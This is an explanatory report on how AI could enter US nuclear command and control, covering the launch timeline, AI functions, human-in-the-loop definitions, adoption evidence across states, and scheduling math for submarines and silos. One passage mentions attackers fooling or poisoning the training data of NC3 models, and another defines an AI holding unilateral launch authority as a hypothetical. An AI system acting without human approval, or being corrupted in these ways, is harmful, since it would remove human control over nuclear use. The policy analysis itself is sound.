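# AI in nuclear decision-making: scheduling, identifying attacks, and why launch authority is likely to stay with humans

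## How is a US nuclear decision made, and where could AI enter it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people through which a state directs its nuclear forces. AI could take over some of this work, such as detecting a missile launch in satellite data or summarising a crisis for a head of government. In principle, an AI system could also be given the power to order a strike. Arguments about AI and nuclear weapons often confuse these two very different proposals. Both are easier to understand by looking at a real chain of command, and the American one is the best documented.

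The US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is large and mostly old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The 2025 edition gives an official estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off without that order. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls this the "always/never" requirement. Its two parts are in tension, so a change that makes launching quicker or surer, whether to software or to locks and codes, tends to need a new check to prevent a weapon from going off without an order.

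### Who can give the order

In the United States, only the president has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service brief, the president needs no agreement from Congress or the military, and neither can overrule the order. The defense secretary may offer advice if asked, but Bruce Blair (2018) notes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the secretary does not confirm the order.

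The one legal check on a launch order is that officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, discussed this duty with the researcher Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) in *All the King's Weapons*. He said he could not imagine senior officers simply going along with an illegal order, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible. The check works only near the top of the chain of command, because a launch crew in an underground bunker has almost no information about why an order came and is trained to presume that it is legal.

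The president's sole authority rests more on tradition than on statute. Harry Truman, who had little part in planning the bomb's first use, took control of it in August 1945, and the National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance permission to use nuclear weapons, an arrangement that ended with the Cold War. The government's 2024 guidance reaffirms that the president alone decides. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy was under way in August 2026, but the change it describes as under discussion concerns what American forces should be able to destroy, not who gives the order.

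### Thirty minutes

The threat of a surprise attack by Russia shaped the system. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for the 30-minute flight. The timetable is one expert's reconstruction, and a real crisis would not follow it, but no public source is more detailed.

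About one minute after launch, infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. The data go to warning teams at several command posts, including STRATCOM in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. By minute four, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must grade their confidence in the threat as none, medium or high. If the grade is medium or high, an officer reaches the president between minute four and minute nine. Operators also connect whichever advisers they can find by telephone or video. Blair writes that in some exercises and real incidents, no advisers joined in time.

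So far the evidence has come from satellites. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15. Their report matters because it allows "dual phenomenology", which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so something that fools one won't necessarily fool the other. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, presents this pairing as the way to get the most credible assessment. A person, the commander of NORAD, still makes the final judgement on whether North America is under attack.

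Published accounts disagree about how much depends on the second sensor. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system issues an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, the president may join the call several minutes before the radars report, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president could order a launch without waiting for them. Perhaps "alert" in the first account means a confirmed assessment, and the early call to the president concerns an unconfirmed warning. Either way, two-sensor confirmation is a practice for judging evidence and does not physically prevent a launch.

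Around minute nine or ten, the STRATCOM commander describes the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, chiefly the expected civilian deaths in Russia. In some situations this briefing might last 30 seconds. The prepared options are in the "black book", inside the briefcase (the "football") that a military aide always carries near the president. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference run by the senior officer on duty at the Pentagon centre. The president can pick a prepared option, ask for a different one or do nothing.

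Suppose the president chooses to strike at about minute 17. The Pentagon centre asks for a code printed on a card called the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. Staff then turn the decision into a message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to unlock the weapons and codes to show that the order is genuine. They send it to submarines, bombers and missile crews by minute 20. The crews compare its codes with the ones in their safes, which takes a couple of minutes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each watch over a squadron of 50, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse.

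Those missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. Russian warheads begin landing at minute 27. American submarines begin firing at about minute 35, and bombers release their weapons many hours later. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Errors can also happen at this stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### How long the president has

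In this sequence, the US launches its silo missiles after it detects incoming missiles but before they land, which is known as launch on warning. The US policy that keeps this option open is called "launch under attack". It is attractive because silos do not move, an enemy knows where they are, and the command posts that would pass on the order are also vulnerable.

This leaves the president little time to think. Blair's timetable allows about seven minutes after the first briefing, and his 2018 article puts the figure at six or less. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, allows two to three minutes at best. These figures differ mainly because analysts make different assumptions about how long the assessment takes. The mechanical part is fairly short by comparison. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing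 the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves 28 or 18 of the 30 minutes for detecting, confirming, telephoning and deciding.

Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, believed that a short deadline pushes a president strongly towards firing. Blair quotes him describing a system built "to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officers call this pressure "jamming". Defenders of the policy, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, reply that having the option to launch under attack does not oblige the president to use it. They argue that the president can wait for better information and is unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. Submarines at sea would probably survive a nuclear attack, so a president who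 waited could still retaliate afterwards, which is called a second strike.

The defenders are right about the formal choice, and the submarines strongly support their point. But Butler was describing what people rehearse, and a president who first hears of the matter at minute six will rely heavily on how people and displays present it. Worryingly, Blair adds that even the closest calls of the Cold War never reached the president, whereas in the decade or so before 2018 the president was notified several times about ambiguous missile launches.

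### A crisis that lasts days

The president may also start the conversation about nuclear use, though surprise attacks get most of the attention. Kehler thinks this would most likely happen during a crisis or regional war with a nuclear-armed opponent, or in a regional war that has grown beyond expectations. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so the president could order their use before any nuclear attack on the country or its allies.

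The formal steps are much the same as in the fast case. The president still talks to a command centre, proves identity and selects an option. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) observes that leaders may have days or weeks. Advisers can meet in person, allies can give their views, and the officer who takes the president's call can ask what is going on. Bombers can leave their bases early, which removes some of the fear of losing them on the ground. If nothing in the black book fits, STRATCOM can build a new option, a process its planners call adaptive planning. Lawyers at three offices review the result on a shortened schedule. A small strike takes relatively little time to plan this way, but one that needs hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives would take too long even for most crises.

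How AI could contribute depends a good deal on how long the decision takes. In the half-hour case, the obvious benefit is speed. AI could speed up detection and the sorting of true alarms from false ones, and make displays clearer. Over several days, attention is scarce. Staff read thousands of intelligence reports, revise plans and argue about what the opponent intends, so software that summarises or drafts could influence the outcome even if it played no part in missile warning.

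### Five functions, and a task for AI in each

US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. The definitions in the table follow Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre. The tasks draw on Saltini and colleagues and on Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They are possible uses of AI, whether or not any government has adopted them.

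| Function | What it covers | A task AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predict which equipment will fail, so that crews can repair it first |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Revise a strike plan after an opponent builds or dismantles missile silos |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Combine satellite and radar data to pick out a missile launch |
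| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons | Summarise the evidence and set out options with their likely consequences |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, to stop or to disable weapons | Find a working route for an order through a damaged network |

The last three take up nearly all of the half hour after a launch. Planning and force management are easy to overlook because they happen in the months and years before, but a president with seven minutes to decide chooses from options that other people have already prepared. Planning starts with presidential guidance on what the weapons are for. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this into more detailed instructions, and military planners then select targets and match weapons to them while lawyers check the options. Software that ranks targets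 or discards plans at that stage would shape the president's decision long before it is made.

AI can also enter from outside NC3. Many NC3 systems also serve conventional operations, and they draw on intelligence networks that people don't think of as nuclear. Shanahan worries most that an analyst elsewhere in the government could use an AI tool to prepare an assessment, which would then reach the president's advisers without their knowing that AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in work that supports nuclear options.

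### Four kinds of software that people call AI

Whether NC3 already uses AI depends on what "AI" means. Engineers use the term for four quite different kinds of system, which fail in different ways.

The oldest kind of AI follows hand-written rules. For example, a system might notify an operator if a heat source is brighter than a certain level and moves like a ballistic missile. Missile-warning systems have long worked this way, as Mishra and Reiner explain. Security planners have liked the approach because the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can trace why. These systems can fail when a situation has no rule or a badly written one.

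Optimisation programs search for the best arrangement among a huge number of possible ones. Somebody has to supply a score that defines "best", together with the limits that any answer must respect. Assigning weapons to targets is a natural example, because the Defense Department's handbook already contains a score, damage expectancy (DE), the chance that a weapon achieves at least a specified level of damage:

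DE = PA × PD, where PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

PD is the probability of that damage if the weapon arrives and detonates. PA is the probability that it arrives, calculated by multiplying the reliability of the weapon system (WSR), its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch (PLS) and its chance of getting through defences (PTP). With invented values of 0.9 for reliability, 0.9 for survival, 0.95 for penetration and 0.9 for damage, the overall chance of achieving the damage is about 0.69. Assigning a second, identical weapon raises it to about 0.91 if the two fail independently, but that weapon is then unavailable for another target. A program can compare thousands of such trade-offs at once. However, it cannot correct a poor scoring formula, so if planners leave fallout over an ally out of both the formula and the plan's limits, the "best" plan may be one that no president would accept.

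A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into categories without hand-written rules. Engineers train it on examples, perhaps thousands of sensor recordings labeled "missile launch" or "something else", and it then gives each new recording a score for each label. Many current classifiers use deep learning, which passes data through many computational layers and does well on complicated patterns in images and signals. However, engineers often cannot explain why a deep-learning classifier gave a particular recording its score. Performance also depends on how closely new events resemble the examples, which is a serious concern when the task is detecting a nuclear attack.

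Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on large amounts of text, and they can summarise documents, answer questions, write plans and, as "agents", carry out a series of steps on a computer. In nuclear command, they would most likely be used for staff work, such as writing briefing papers, summarising overnight intelligence and listing options. Their output reads fluently even when it is wrong, and the same question can produce different answers. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions.

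A working system may combine several techniques. A classifier might flag a launch, a rule might determine whom to notify, an optimisation program might select weapons, and a language model might write the summary that the president sees. A claim about the "AI reliability" of such a system means little unless it specifies which part it refers to.

### Advice and authority

Engineers and officials say a human is "in the loop" if a system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a program that prepares a launch order with a human in the loop would wait for the president's approval. With a human on the loop, it would send the order after 60 seconds unless somebody pressed a stop button. If the person were dead, cut off or unsure, the second program would start a nuclear war, while the first would do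 nothing.

The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop, but that phrase doesn't specify which of the people now involved must stay. The current chain includes the warning teams, the NORAD commander, the president, the staff who write the order, and the launch crews. A government could replace several of them with software and still truthfully say that a human approves every launch.

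Unilateral AI authority is a narrower idea. It means an arrangement in which an AI system could order or carry out nuclear use without a human approving that use. The definition doesn't depend on how capable or influential the system is. If a language model recommends a strike and a frightened president agrees within a minute, its output was only advice. The advice may have been terrible and the approval may have been close to automatic, but the launch still required the president's approval. A crude rule-based system that could launch missiles without human approval would have unilateral authority even if it never launched one.

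Two harder cases help clarify what counts as unilateral AI authority. If software replaced the launch crews and sent a genuine presidential order straight to the missiles, the country would lose a safeguard, but a human would still have approved the strike, so the AI would have no authority of its own. If a leader instead switched on a system in advance and instructed it to retaliate if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the capital, the AI would have unilateral authority. A person would have chosen those conditions, perhaps with great care, but nobody would have looked at the evidence on the day and approved that launch. The Cold War presidents who delegated launch authority to military commanders did not go this far, because a commander still had to decide whether to use it.

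## Why would a government want AI in this chain, and how far has adoption gone?

American commanders have been fairly open about wanting AI in nuclear command to support the president's decision by reading sensor data, preparing options, moving messages and keeping intruders out of the network. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), a defence news report, describes a March 2025 conference panel where Air Force and Space Force officers explained the reasons.

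Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, said that if the military ignored AI, "then we're going to lose, and I'm not interested in losing". He also expected newer digital systems to produce a great deal of data, and thought the speed of processing it probably mattered most.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had made a similar case the previous autumn. As TWZ also reports, he wanted AI to preserve terabytes of data that would "otherwise hit the floor", speed up intelligence work and track the status of his own forces. His clearest example was a president who tells STRATCOM what the forces should achieve and asks how they could do it. Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours.

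That example applies to a slow crisis. In the half hour after a surprise launch, the president can't wait a couple of hours and would probably pick an option already in the black book. AI would save less time there than people often suggest, because much of the delay is physical. Ground radars can't detect a missile until it rises into their view, and software can't make that happen sooner. Software could shorten the steps that people perform, such as grading a warning or connecting advisers. Those steps take only a few minutes, but two extra minutes would matter to a president who has seven minutes to decide.

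A faster assessment might not give the president longer to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a day-long workshop in February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. Some feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and so speed up the whole crisis. They also pointed out that a government can give its leader more time in other ways, such as by changing its doctrine. They knew of no agreed American method for comparing AI with those alternatives.

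The commanders all promise that people will stay in charge, but some promises cover more than others. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who was on the panel with Neuman, said that a human, the president, will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Cotton went further in written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, promising that the United States would keep a person in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the work of the warning teams and perhaps the planners. Letting software grade a missile warning with nobody checking it would break Cotton's promise but not Gebara's.

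### Moving messages and guarding the network

Neuman's most specific proposal was for AI to pick the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to a bomber, submarine or missile crew. In a future network, he said, signals would be going "in 100 different directions", and a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy might have compromised.

Part of this is a familiar optimisation problem. Each link in the network has a delay and a probability, p, of being sound, meaning that it works and no enemy has interfered with it. If the links fail independently, the chance that a whole route is sound is the product of the chances for its links:

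P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical example, a fast route has two links, each with a 95% chance of being sound, so the whole route has a 90% chance. A slower route has three links, each with a 99% chance, so the whole route has a 97% chance. Once someone decides how much delay to accept for a safer route, ordinary route-finding software, like that in a car's navigation system, can search a very large number of routes. Estimating the probabilities is much harder. A classifier might do it from patterns of noise and traffic, but an enemy who has taken over a link will try to make it look healthy.

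A cruder solution is to send the order by both routes. In this example, the chance that at least one route is sound rises to 0.997. But the chance that both are sound is only about 0.88, so an eavesdropper has more opportunities. How much AI routing would add depends on whether commanders are more afraid of losing a message or exposing it.

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study of the five long-established nuclear powers, treats a fault in route selection as doing little harm compared with a fault in a system that advises leaders. This seems right for a single message, because crews check the codes on an order, and a bad route can delay an order but can't forge one. The comparison is less reassuring if one program routes every message, since a single fault could then delay every launch order, or an order to stop.

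Neuman's reasoning has a gap. He wanted AI because humans can't tell which routes are safe, and he wanted a human in the loop because corrupt data could spoil the AI's output without anyone knowing. That person could confirm that the message was correct, which is the job Neuman described, but would have to trust the AI's route.

Network defence has moved beyond proposals. Cotton's testimony describes a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress ordered and STRATCOM leads. It aims to monitor NC3 systems of many makes and ages in a standard way, so that defenders can detect attempted intrusions and respond in time. Cotton wanted to add machine learning to it where it fits. Such software typically learns normal traffic patterns and flags departures from them, such as a terminal contacting a machine for the first time.

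This task suits machine learning better than missile warning does. Networks constantly produce examples of normal traffic, defenders can stage practice attacks, and a false alarm usually wastes only some of an analyst's time. The risk grows if the software can cut off suspicious links on its own, because it might also block a genuine order. In the workshop's background paper, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson warn that attackers can also target the model itself, either by fooling it with changes too small for a person to notice or by tampering with its training data.

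### Replacing old equipment

Modernisation is one reason the network needs more defending. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes an NC3 system with many analogue components that the military is only now replacing with digital ones. Digital equipment can be faster and easier to connect, but it also gives hackers more to attack. General Stephen Davis told senators in April 2026 that the system still rests on Cold War-era architecture (*FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's deputy and nominated successor, had sounded calmer in written answers the previous October, calling NC3 "assured, reliable, resilient, and credible". They could both be right, since old equipment can work well while spare parts are still available.

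Cotton's priorities for the replacement programme include a new airborne command post, new aircraft to relay orders to submarines, satellite communications, missile-warning systems and the land-based radio transmitters that reach submarines. In March 2025, work on much of the next generation was still mostly planning. STRATCOM had published three approved statements of what new NC3 systems must be able to do, and expected to publish six more that fiscal year.

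The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States will spend $946 billion over ten years to operate, sustain, modernise and buy nuclear forces, including missiles, submarines, bombers and command systems. The $154 billion estimate for NC3 is about a sixth of that total. The Pentagon expects nuclear forces to take 6–7% of the defence budget during modernisation, a share that Correll called modest. None of these figures shows AI spending separately.

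Old equipment is holding back the adoption of AI for now, despite all this building work. The Federation of American Scientists reports that much of the system is not modern enough to support AI in operations. Responsibility is also scattered. STRATCOM's commander formally leads the NC3 enterprise and has a dedicated centre to help, but Hays argues that other organisations still hold too many of the responsibilities. The workshop participants saw the delay as useful because it leaves time to decide where AI belongs before engineers settle the designs.

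### What the United States uses now

Expert accounts of how far adoption has gone seem to conflict. Participants in the February 2025 workshop agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. That September, Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intends to integrate AI directly into nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, integration was underway by September 2026.

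Much of this is a disagreement about what "AI" means. The workshop's example of AI in early warning was software that combines data from several command centres, which its summary classes as "classic", rule-based AI. But Wolfsthal and Stephenson wrote in their background paper for the same participants that AI in NC3 generally means machine learning as opposed to rule-based software, a definition that excludes the workshop's main example.

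Other writers on early warning differ on what counts as AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says that existing systems use "semi-automated technologies" and discusses AI as a possible improvement on them. Saltini counts rule-based software as AI, so she traces AI in NC3 back to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both automated some of the logistics behind launch orders, some missile targeting and some processing of radar data. Both then found that automated warning was prone to false alarms and kept people to check it.

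People also disagree about where NC3 ends. The Nuclear Threat Initiative looks at the whole nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment. By that definition, an analyst who uses a language model to study a foreign army might count as part of the trend. Shanahan's statement concerned direct integration, which excludes that analyst, although he worries about AI output reaching the president's briefing this way. Scharre and Depp were discussing priorities, so lower-priority work could still be underway. They say the Pentagon currently puts AI for planning, intelligence, operations and office work ahead of AI for NC3, and that work on NC3 cybersecurity continues.

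Definitions don't fully explain the difference between these accounts, however. Wolfsthal and Stephenson also write that the American military has used "narrow AI tools" for years to process signals intelligence and early-warning data, inside and outside NC3. They do not say whether those tools learn from data. If the tools do, machine learning is already closer to the warning chain than Shanahan's assessment suggests.

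Cotton's statements are also hard to reconcile with Shanahan's. In October 2024 Cotton said that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools, which sounds like an intention to integrate AI, unless decision support is too indirect to count. His written testimony five months later was more tentative. He wrote that STRATCOM "will use" AI, but that it needed data scientists and had yet to "bridge the gap toward adopting" the technology in nuclear systems. Hays takes this passage as a sign of growing momentum, but Cotton was also admitting that adoption had not gone far.

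The public evidence on American use comes to roughly this:

| Use | Kind of software | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Combining warning data from several command centres | Hand-written rules | In use by February 2025 |
| Processing signals intelligence and warning data | "Narrow AI", exact type unknown | In use for years |
| Detecting intrusions into NC3 networks | Data analysis, with machine learning to be added | Pilot in 2025, with AI work continuing in June 2026 |
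| Preparing options for leaders | Unknown | In development in October 2024 |
| Choosing routes for messages | Probably optimisation with some machine learning | Neuman's proposal in March 2025 |
| Writing or summarising text within NC3 | Language models | No clear public evidence in 2025 |

### China, Russia, Britain and France

Evidence about other countries is much thinner. Saltini commissioned literature surveys from non-governmental experts on China, France, Russia and Britain, then held workshops with specialists from those countries and the United States. Her main result is a table of what officials and experts in each country think AI would be good for, which is weak evidence of adoption because people can praise a technology for years without buying it. The study is also old for AI research, dating from November 2023. She concludes that all five states already have some AI in their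 nuclear command systems, but she means older techniques that have little in common with today's leading models.

French officials mention using AI for early warning, cross-checking intelligence from different sources, comparing courses of action and protecting communications against cyberattack. British officials mention using it to combine data, detect targets and support planners. Most of these uses would apply to any modern military. Saltini notes that the debate among these governments about generative AI in defence did not refer specifically to nuclear weapons, and she warns against inferring from this that they do or do not plan to use it there.

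Official Chinese sources emphasise using AI for early warning, command and decision-making, and missile guidance. Chinese analysts also suggest more ambitious uses, such as predicting where an enemy will deploy nuclear weapons, but describe the technology as too immature to support nuclear decisions. Saltini found an informal consensus among policy experts, academics and some military officers that AI will not replace people in strategic decisions.

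The American workshop, briefed by two academic specialists on China, described China's military as moving towards "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralised command, but acknowledged that little public information was available. Centralisation could encourage the use of AI, which might help a single leader follow a complicated crisis, but it could also slow adoption, because Xi Jinping has gathered power into his own hands and would have to be willing to trust a machine's judgement.

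Saltini's table lists no official Russian sources, but its Russian entries include some of the most direct claims that AI is already in use. Russian experts say that AI already helps guard fixed and mobile sites and patrol routes, and supports day-to-day decisions and the management of combat operations. They also see a possible role for it in planning retaliation, and perhaps in sending launch orders semi-automatically. These possible uses would matter far more than site security. Saltini's study does not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

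### How strong is the pressure?

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption behind Neuman's fear of losing, that nuclear forces are in the same race as conventional ones. In a conventional war, an army that finds targets faster can hit more of them the same day, and its commanders soon learn whether the software helped. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Nuclear forces have not fought since 1945, so their planners get almost no real feedback. They prepare most of the options in advance, and one mistake could be irreversible. Waiting five years for better software would do little harm compared with such a mistake.

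People who work on these systems seem to share this caution. Workshop participants with government experience said nobody wants to take risks with NC3. Saltini cites experts who think AI is entering nuclear command more slowly than other parts of the military because current algorithms are unpredictable and opaque.

It is also unclear what the United States would lose if China had better AI in its command system. Routing messages faster would not help China destroy American submarines. AI that could find submarines or mobile launchers would be dangerous, and some workshop participants thought American AI might threaten China's mobile missiles in this way. But the obvious response is to hide the missiles better, and AI in a country's own warning system would not help with that.

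Saltini points out that a state which doubts its missiles would survive an attack may turn to launch on warning. It would then have a strong reason to want the fastest possible warning. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed, add to the pressure if leaders believe that people can't assess them in time. The fear of falling behind can also reinforce itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes. Those assumptions could lead both countries to speed up their own work, even if both are wrong.

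Governments could also adopt AI under very little pressure. Wolfsthal and Stephenson think AI may become part of core NC3 systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. For example, a communications network that the Air Force buys in 2030 might contain machine learning because its commercial parts do.

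## What scheduling problems does a nuclear force have, and can AI solve them?

Every plan for using nuclear weapons depends on submarines, missiles and bombers being ready. Somebody has to decide, often months ahead, which submarine goes in for repairs, which silo gets a maintenance team and which officers work on which day. Software can do much of this well, and some of the best methods are older than machine learning. The American military has had more trouble collecting the data and acting on the results than producing the schedules. Planning during a crisis is mathematically similar, but mistakes are much harder to catch.

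### The force that needs scheduling

The US Navy has 14 Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines, eight in the Pacific and six in the Atlantic. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate that eight to ten are usually at sea. Four or five of those are on full alert in their patrol areas, and the others could get there within hours or days. The submarines make 30 to 36 patrols a year, lasting 77 days on average. Those figures imply that six to eight are on patrol at a time, slightly fewer than the estimate for submarines at sea, perhaps because they also spend time at sea outside formal patrols. Planners have to define what counts as "available" before they ask software to keep a certain number of submarines available.

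The fleet has some slack now because the Navy finished its last long refuelling overhaul in February 2023, and only ordinary repairs keep boats in port. That slack won't last, because the first Ohio-class boat is due to retire in 2027 and the first Columbia-class boat may arrive as late as March 2029. If the Navy extends the life of only one old boat, the fleet will drop below 12 boats for about three years.

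The Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in 450 silos across five states, so 50 silos can be empty at any time. It will need those empty silos when it installs the replacement missile, Sentinel. A 2023 plan allowed at least ten months of work on each silo. At that rate, with 50 silos out of service at a time, work on all 450 would take at least 90 months, or seven and a half years. Digging new silos beside the old ones would ease this limit. Meanwhile, the Minuteman, which dates from 1970, has to last longer than planned, and the Air Force has permission to run fewer test launches each year to save missiles and parts.

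Nuclear missions, conventional missions, and deployments to Europe and the Pacific all use the same bombers. The Air Force has 19 B-2s and 76 B-52s, and 46 of the B-52s can carry nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 60 bombers have nuclear missions, though fewer are in working order on any given day.

The missile force also needs two officers underground in each of its 45 launch control centres at all times. If a shift lasts a day, schedulers must fill 2,700 officer-shifts in a 30-day month while allowing for leave, training and illness.

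These schedules depend on each other. A spare part is no use if the only technicians qualified to fit it are at another silo hours away. *Air Force Maintenance Scheduling*, a page from Stottler Henke, which sells scheduling software, lists scarce specialists, equipment downtime, supply problems and scattered silos among the things that make missile maintenance hard to plan.

### Six submarines and twelve months

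Mathematicians call this kind of problem constrained optimisation. As in matching weapons to targets, the program needs a score (the objective) and limits (the constraints). The choices it makes are called decision variables.

Take an invented fleet of six submarines. Each needs one three-month refit, and all the refits must start and finish within the same 12 months. The decision variable x(b, m) equals 1 if boat b starts its refit in month m, and 0 otherwise. If the navy wants at least K boats available in every month, the problem is:

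Choose x(b, m) to minimise the sum of c(b, m) × x(b, m)

subject to:

- for each boat b, the sum of x(b, m) over all months m = 1
- for each month t, the sum over all boats of x(b, t) + x(b, t−1) + x(b, t−2) ≤ 6 − K

The first constraint gives every boat exactly one refit. The second counts the boats that started a refit in the current month or the previous two, since those are still in refit. The number c(b, m) is the penalty for starting boat b's refit in month m, which might include an interrupted patrol or overtime at the yard.

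Suppose the navy wants five boats available. Only one can then be in refit at a time, which provides 12 boat-months of refit time in the year, but six three-month refits need 18. No software can schedule all six within the year under these rules, though it can identify which rules would have to change. The refits would fit if each took two months, or if the navy allowed 18 months to complete them.

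Keeping four boats available allows two refits at a time, which gives 24 boat-months in a year. The navy can refit the boats in pairs and finish by the end of September. But having enough boat-months doesn't guarantee that a schedule exists. Although three seven-month refits would need only 21 boat-months, two of them would have to use the same refit slot one after the other, which takes 14 months.

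Now suppose boat A's refit overruns by two months. Boats C and D can't both start in April, because A still occupies one of the two slots. There are at least two sensible ways to re-plan:

| Boat | Original plan | Least total delay | Fewest boats moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January–March | January–May | January–May |
| B | January–March | January–March | January–March |
| C | April–June | April–June | April–June |
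| D | April–June | June–August | October–December |
| E | July–September | July–September | July–September |
| F | July–September | September–November | July–September |

The first new plan delays two boats by two months each. The second keeps F's schedule unchanged but delays D by six months. A program can't rank the two plans until somebody decides whether total delay matters more than disrupting a second crew, and whether D can safely wait until October.

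Even this small problem has a million (10^6) possible schedules, because each of the six boats can start its refit in any of the ten months from January to October. Only about 65,000 of those schedules keep four boats available throughout. For 14 boats over five years, each three-month refit can start in any of 58 months, which gives 58^14, or about 5 × 10^24, possible schedules. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 150 million years to check them all.

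### Solvers, predictors and language models

An exact solver is a program that finds the best schedule under the stated rules and proves that no other is better, or proves that no schedule meets the rules. It doesn't have to check every schedule, because it can rule out large groups at once. If it tries starting refits of boats A, B and C in January, three boats are already in refit, which breaks the rules, so it can discard all 1,000 ways of scheduling the other three. It also abandons a partial schedule when even an optimistic estimate of its final score is worse than the score of a complete schedule it has already found.

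Stottler Henke (2024) argues that the time an exact search takes grows exponentially with the number of tasks and constraints, which makes it impractical for large operations. The company's own product relies on expert rules of thumb instead, so it has a commercial reason to stress this limit. It is right about the worst cases, but the number of possible schedules is a poor guide to difficulty. Scheduling fourteen submarines under simple rules would be a modest problem for a modern solver. Scheduling thousands of maintenance jobs that share people, vehicles and parts could be harder, and planners might accept a very good schedule without proof that it is the best.

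A machine-learning predictor could improve the numbers that go into the solver. Trained on past refits, it might estimate that boat A has a 40% chance of overrunning. The solver could then put A in the July–September slot, where a two-month overrun would run into empty months and no other boat would have to move. (If A is likely to overrun because it is in poor condition, making it wait could be a bad idea, so the delay needs a cost too.)

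Predictors can also estimate when individual parts will fail. In predictive maintenance, technicians replace a part when data suggest it will soon break, instead of waiting for a fixed date or a breakdown. Suppose dealing with an unexpected failure takes 20 times as much effort as replacing the part early. Early replacement is then worthwhile if the part's chance of failing before the next planned visit is above one in 20. Applying this rule requires reliable probabilities, which are hard to get for a fleet of 19 bombers or for a part that has failed only twice. At the March 2025 panel that TWZ covered, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested a similar use of AI for NC3 equipment, finding trends in past data to plan maintenance and upgrades.

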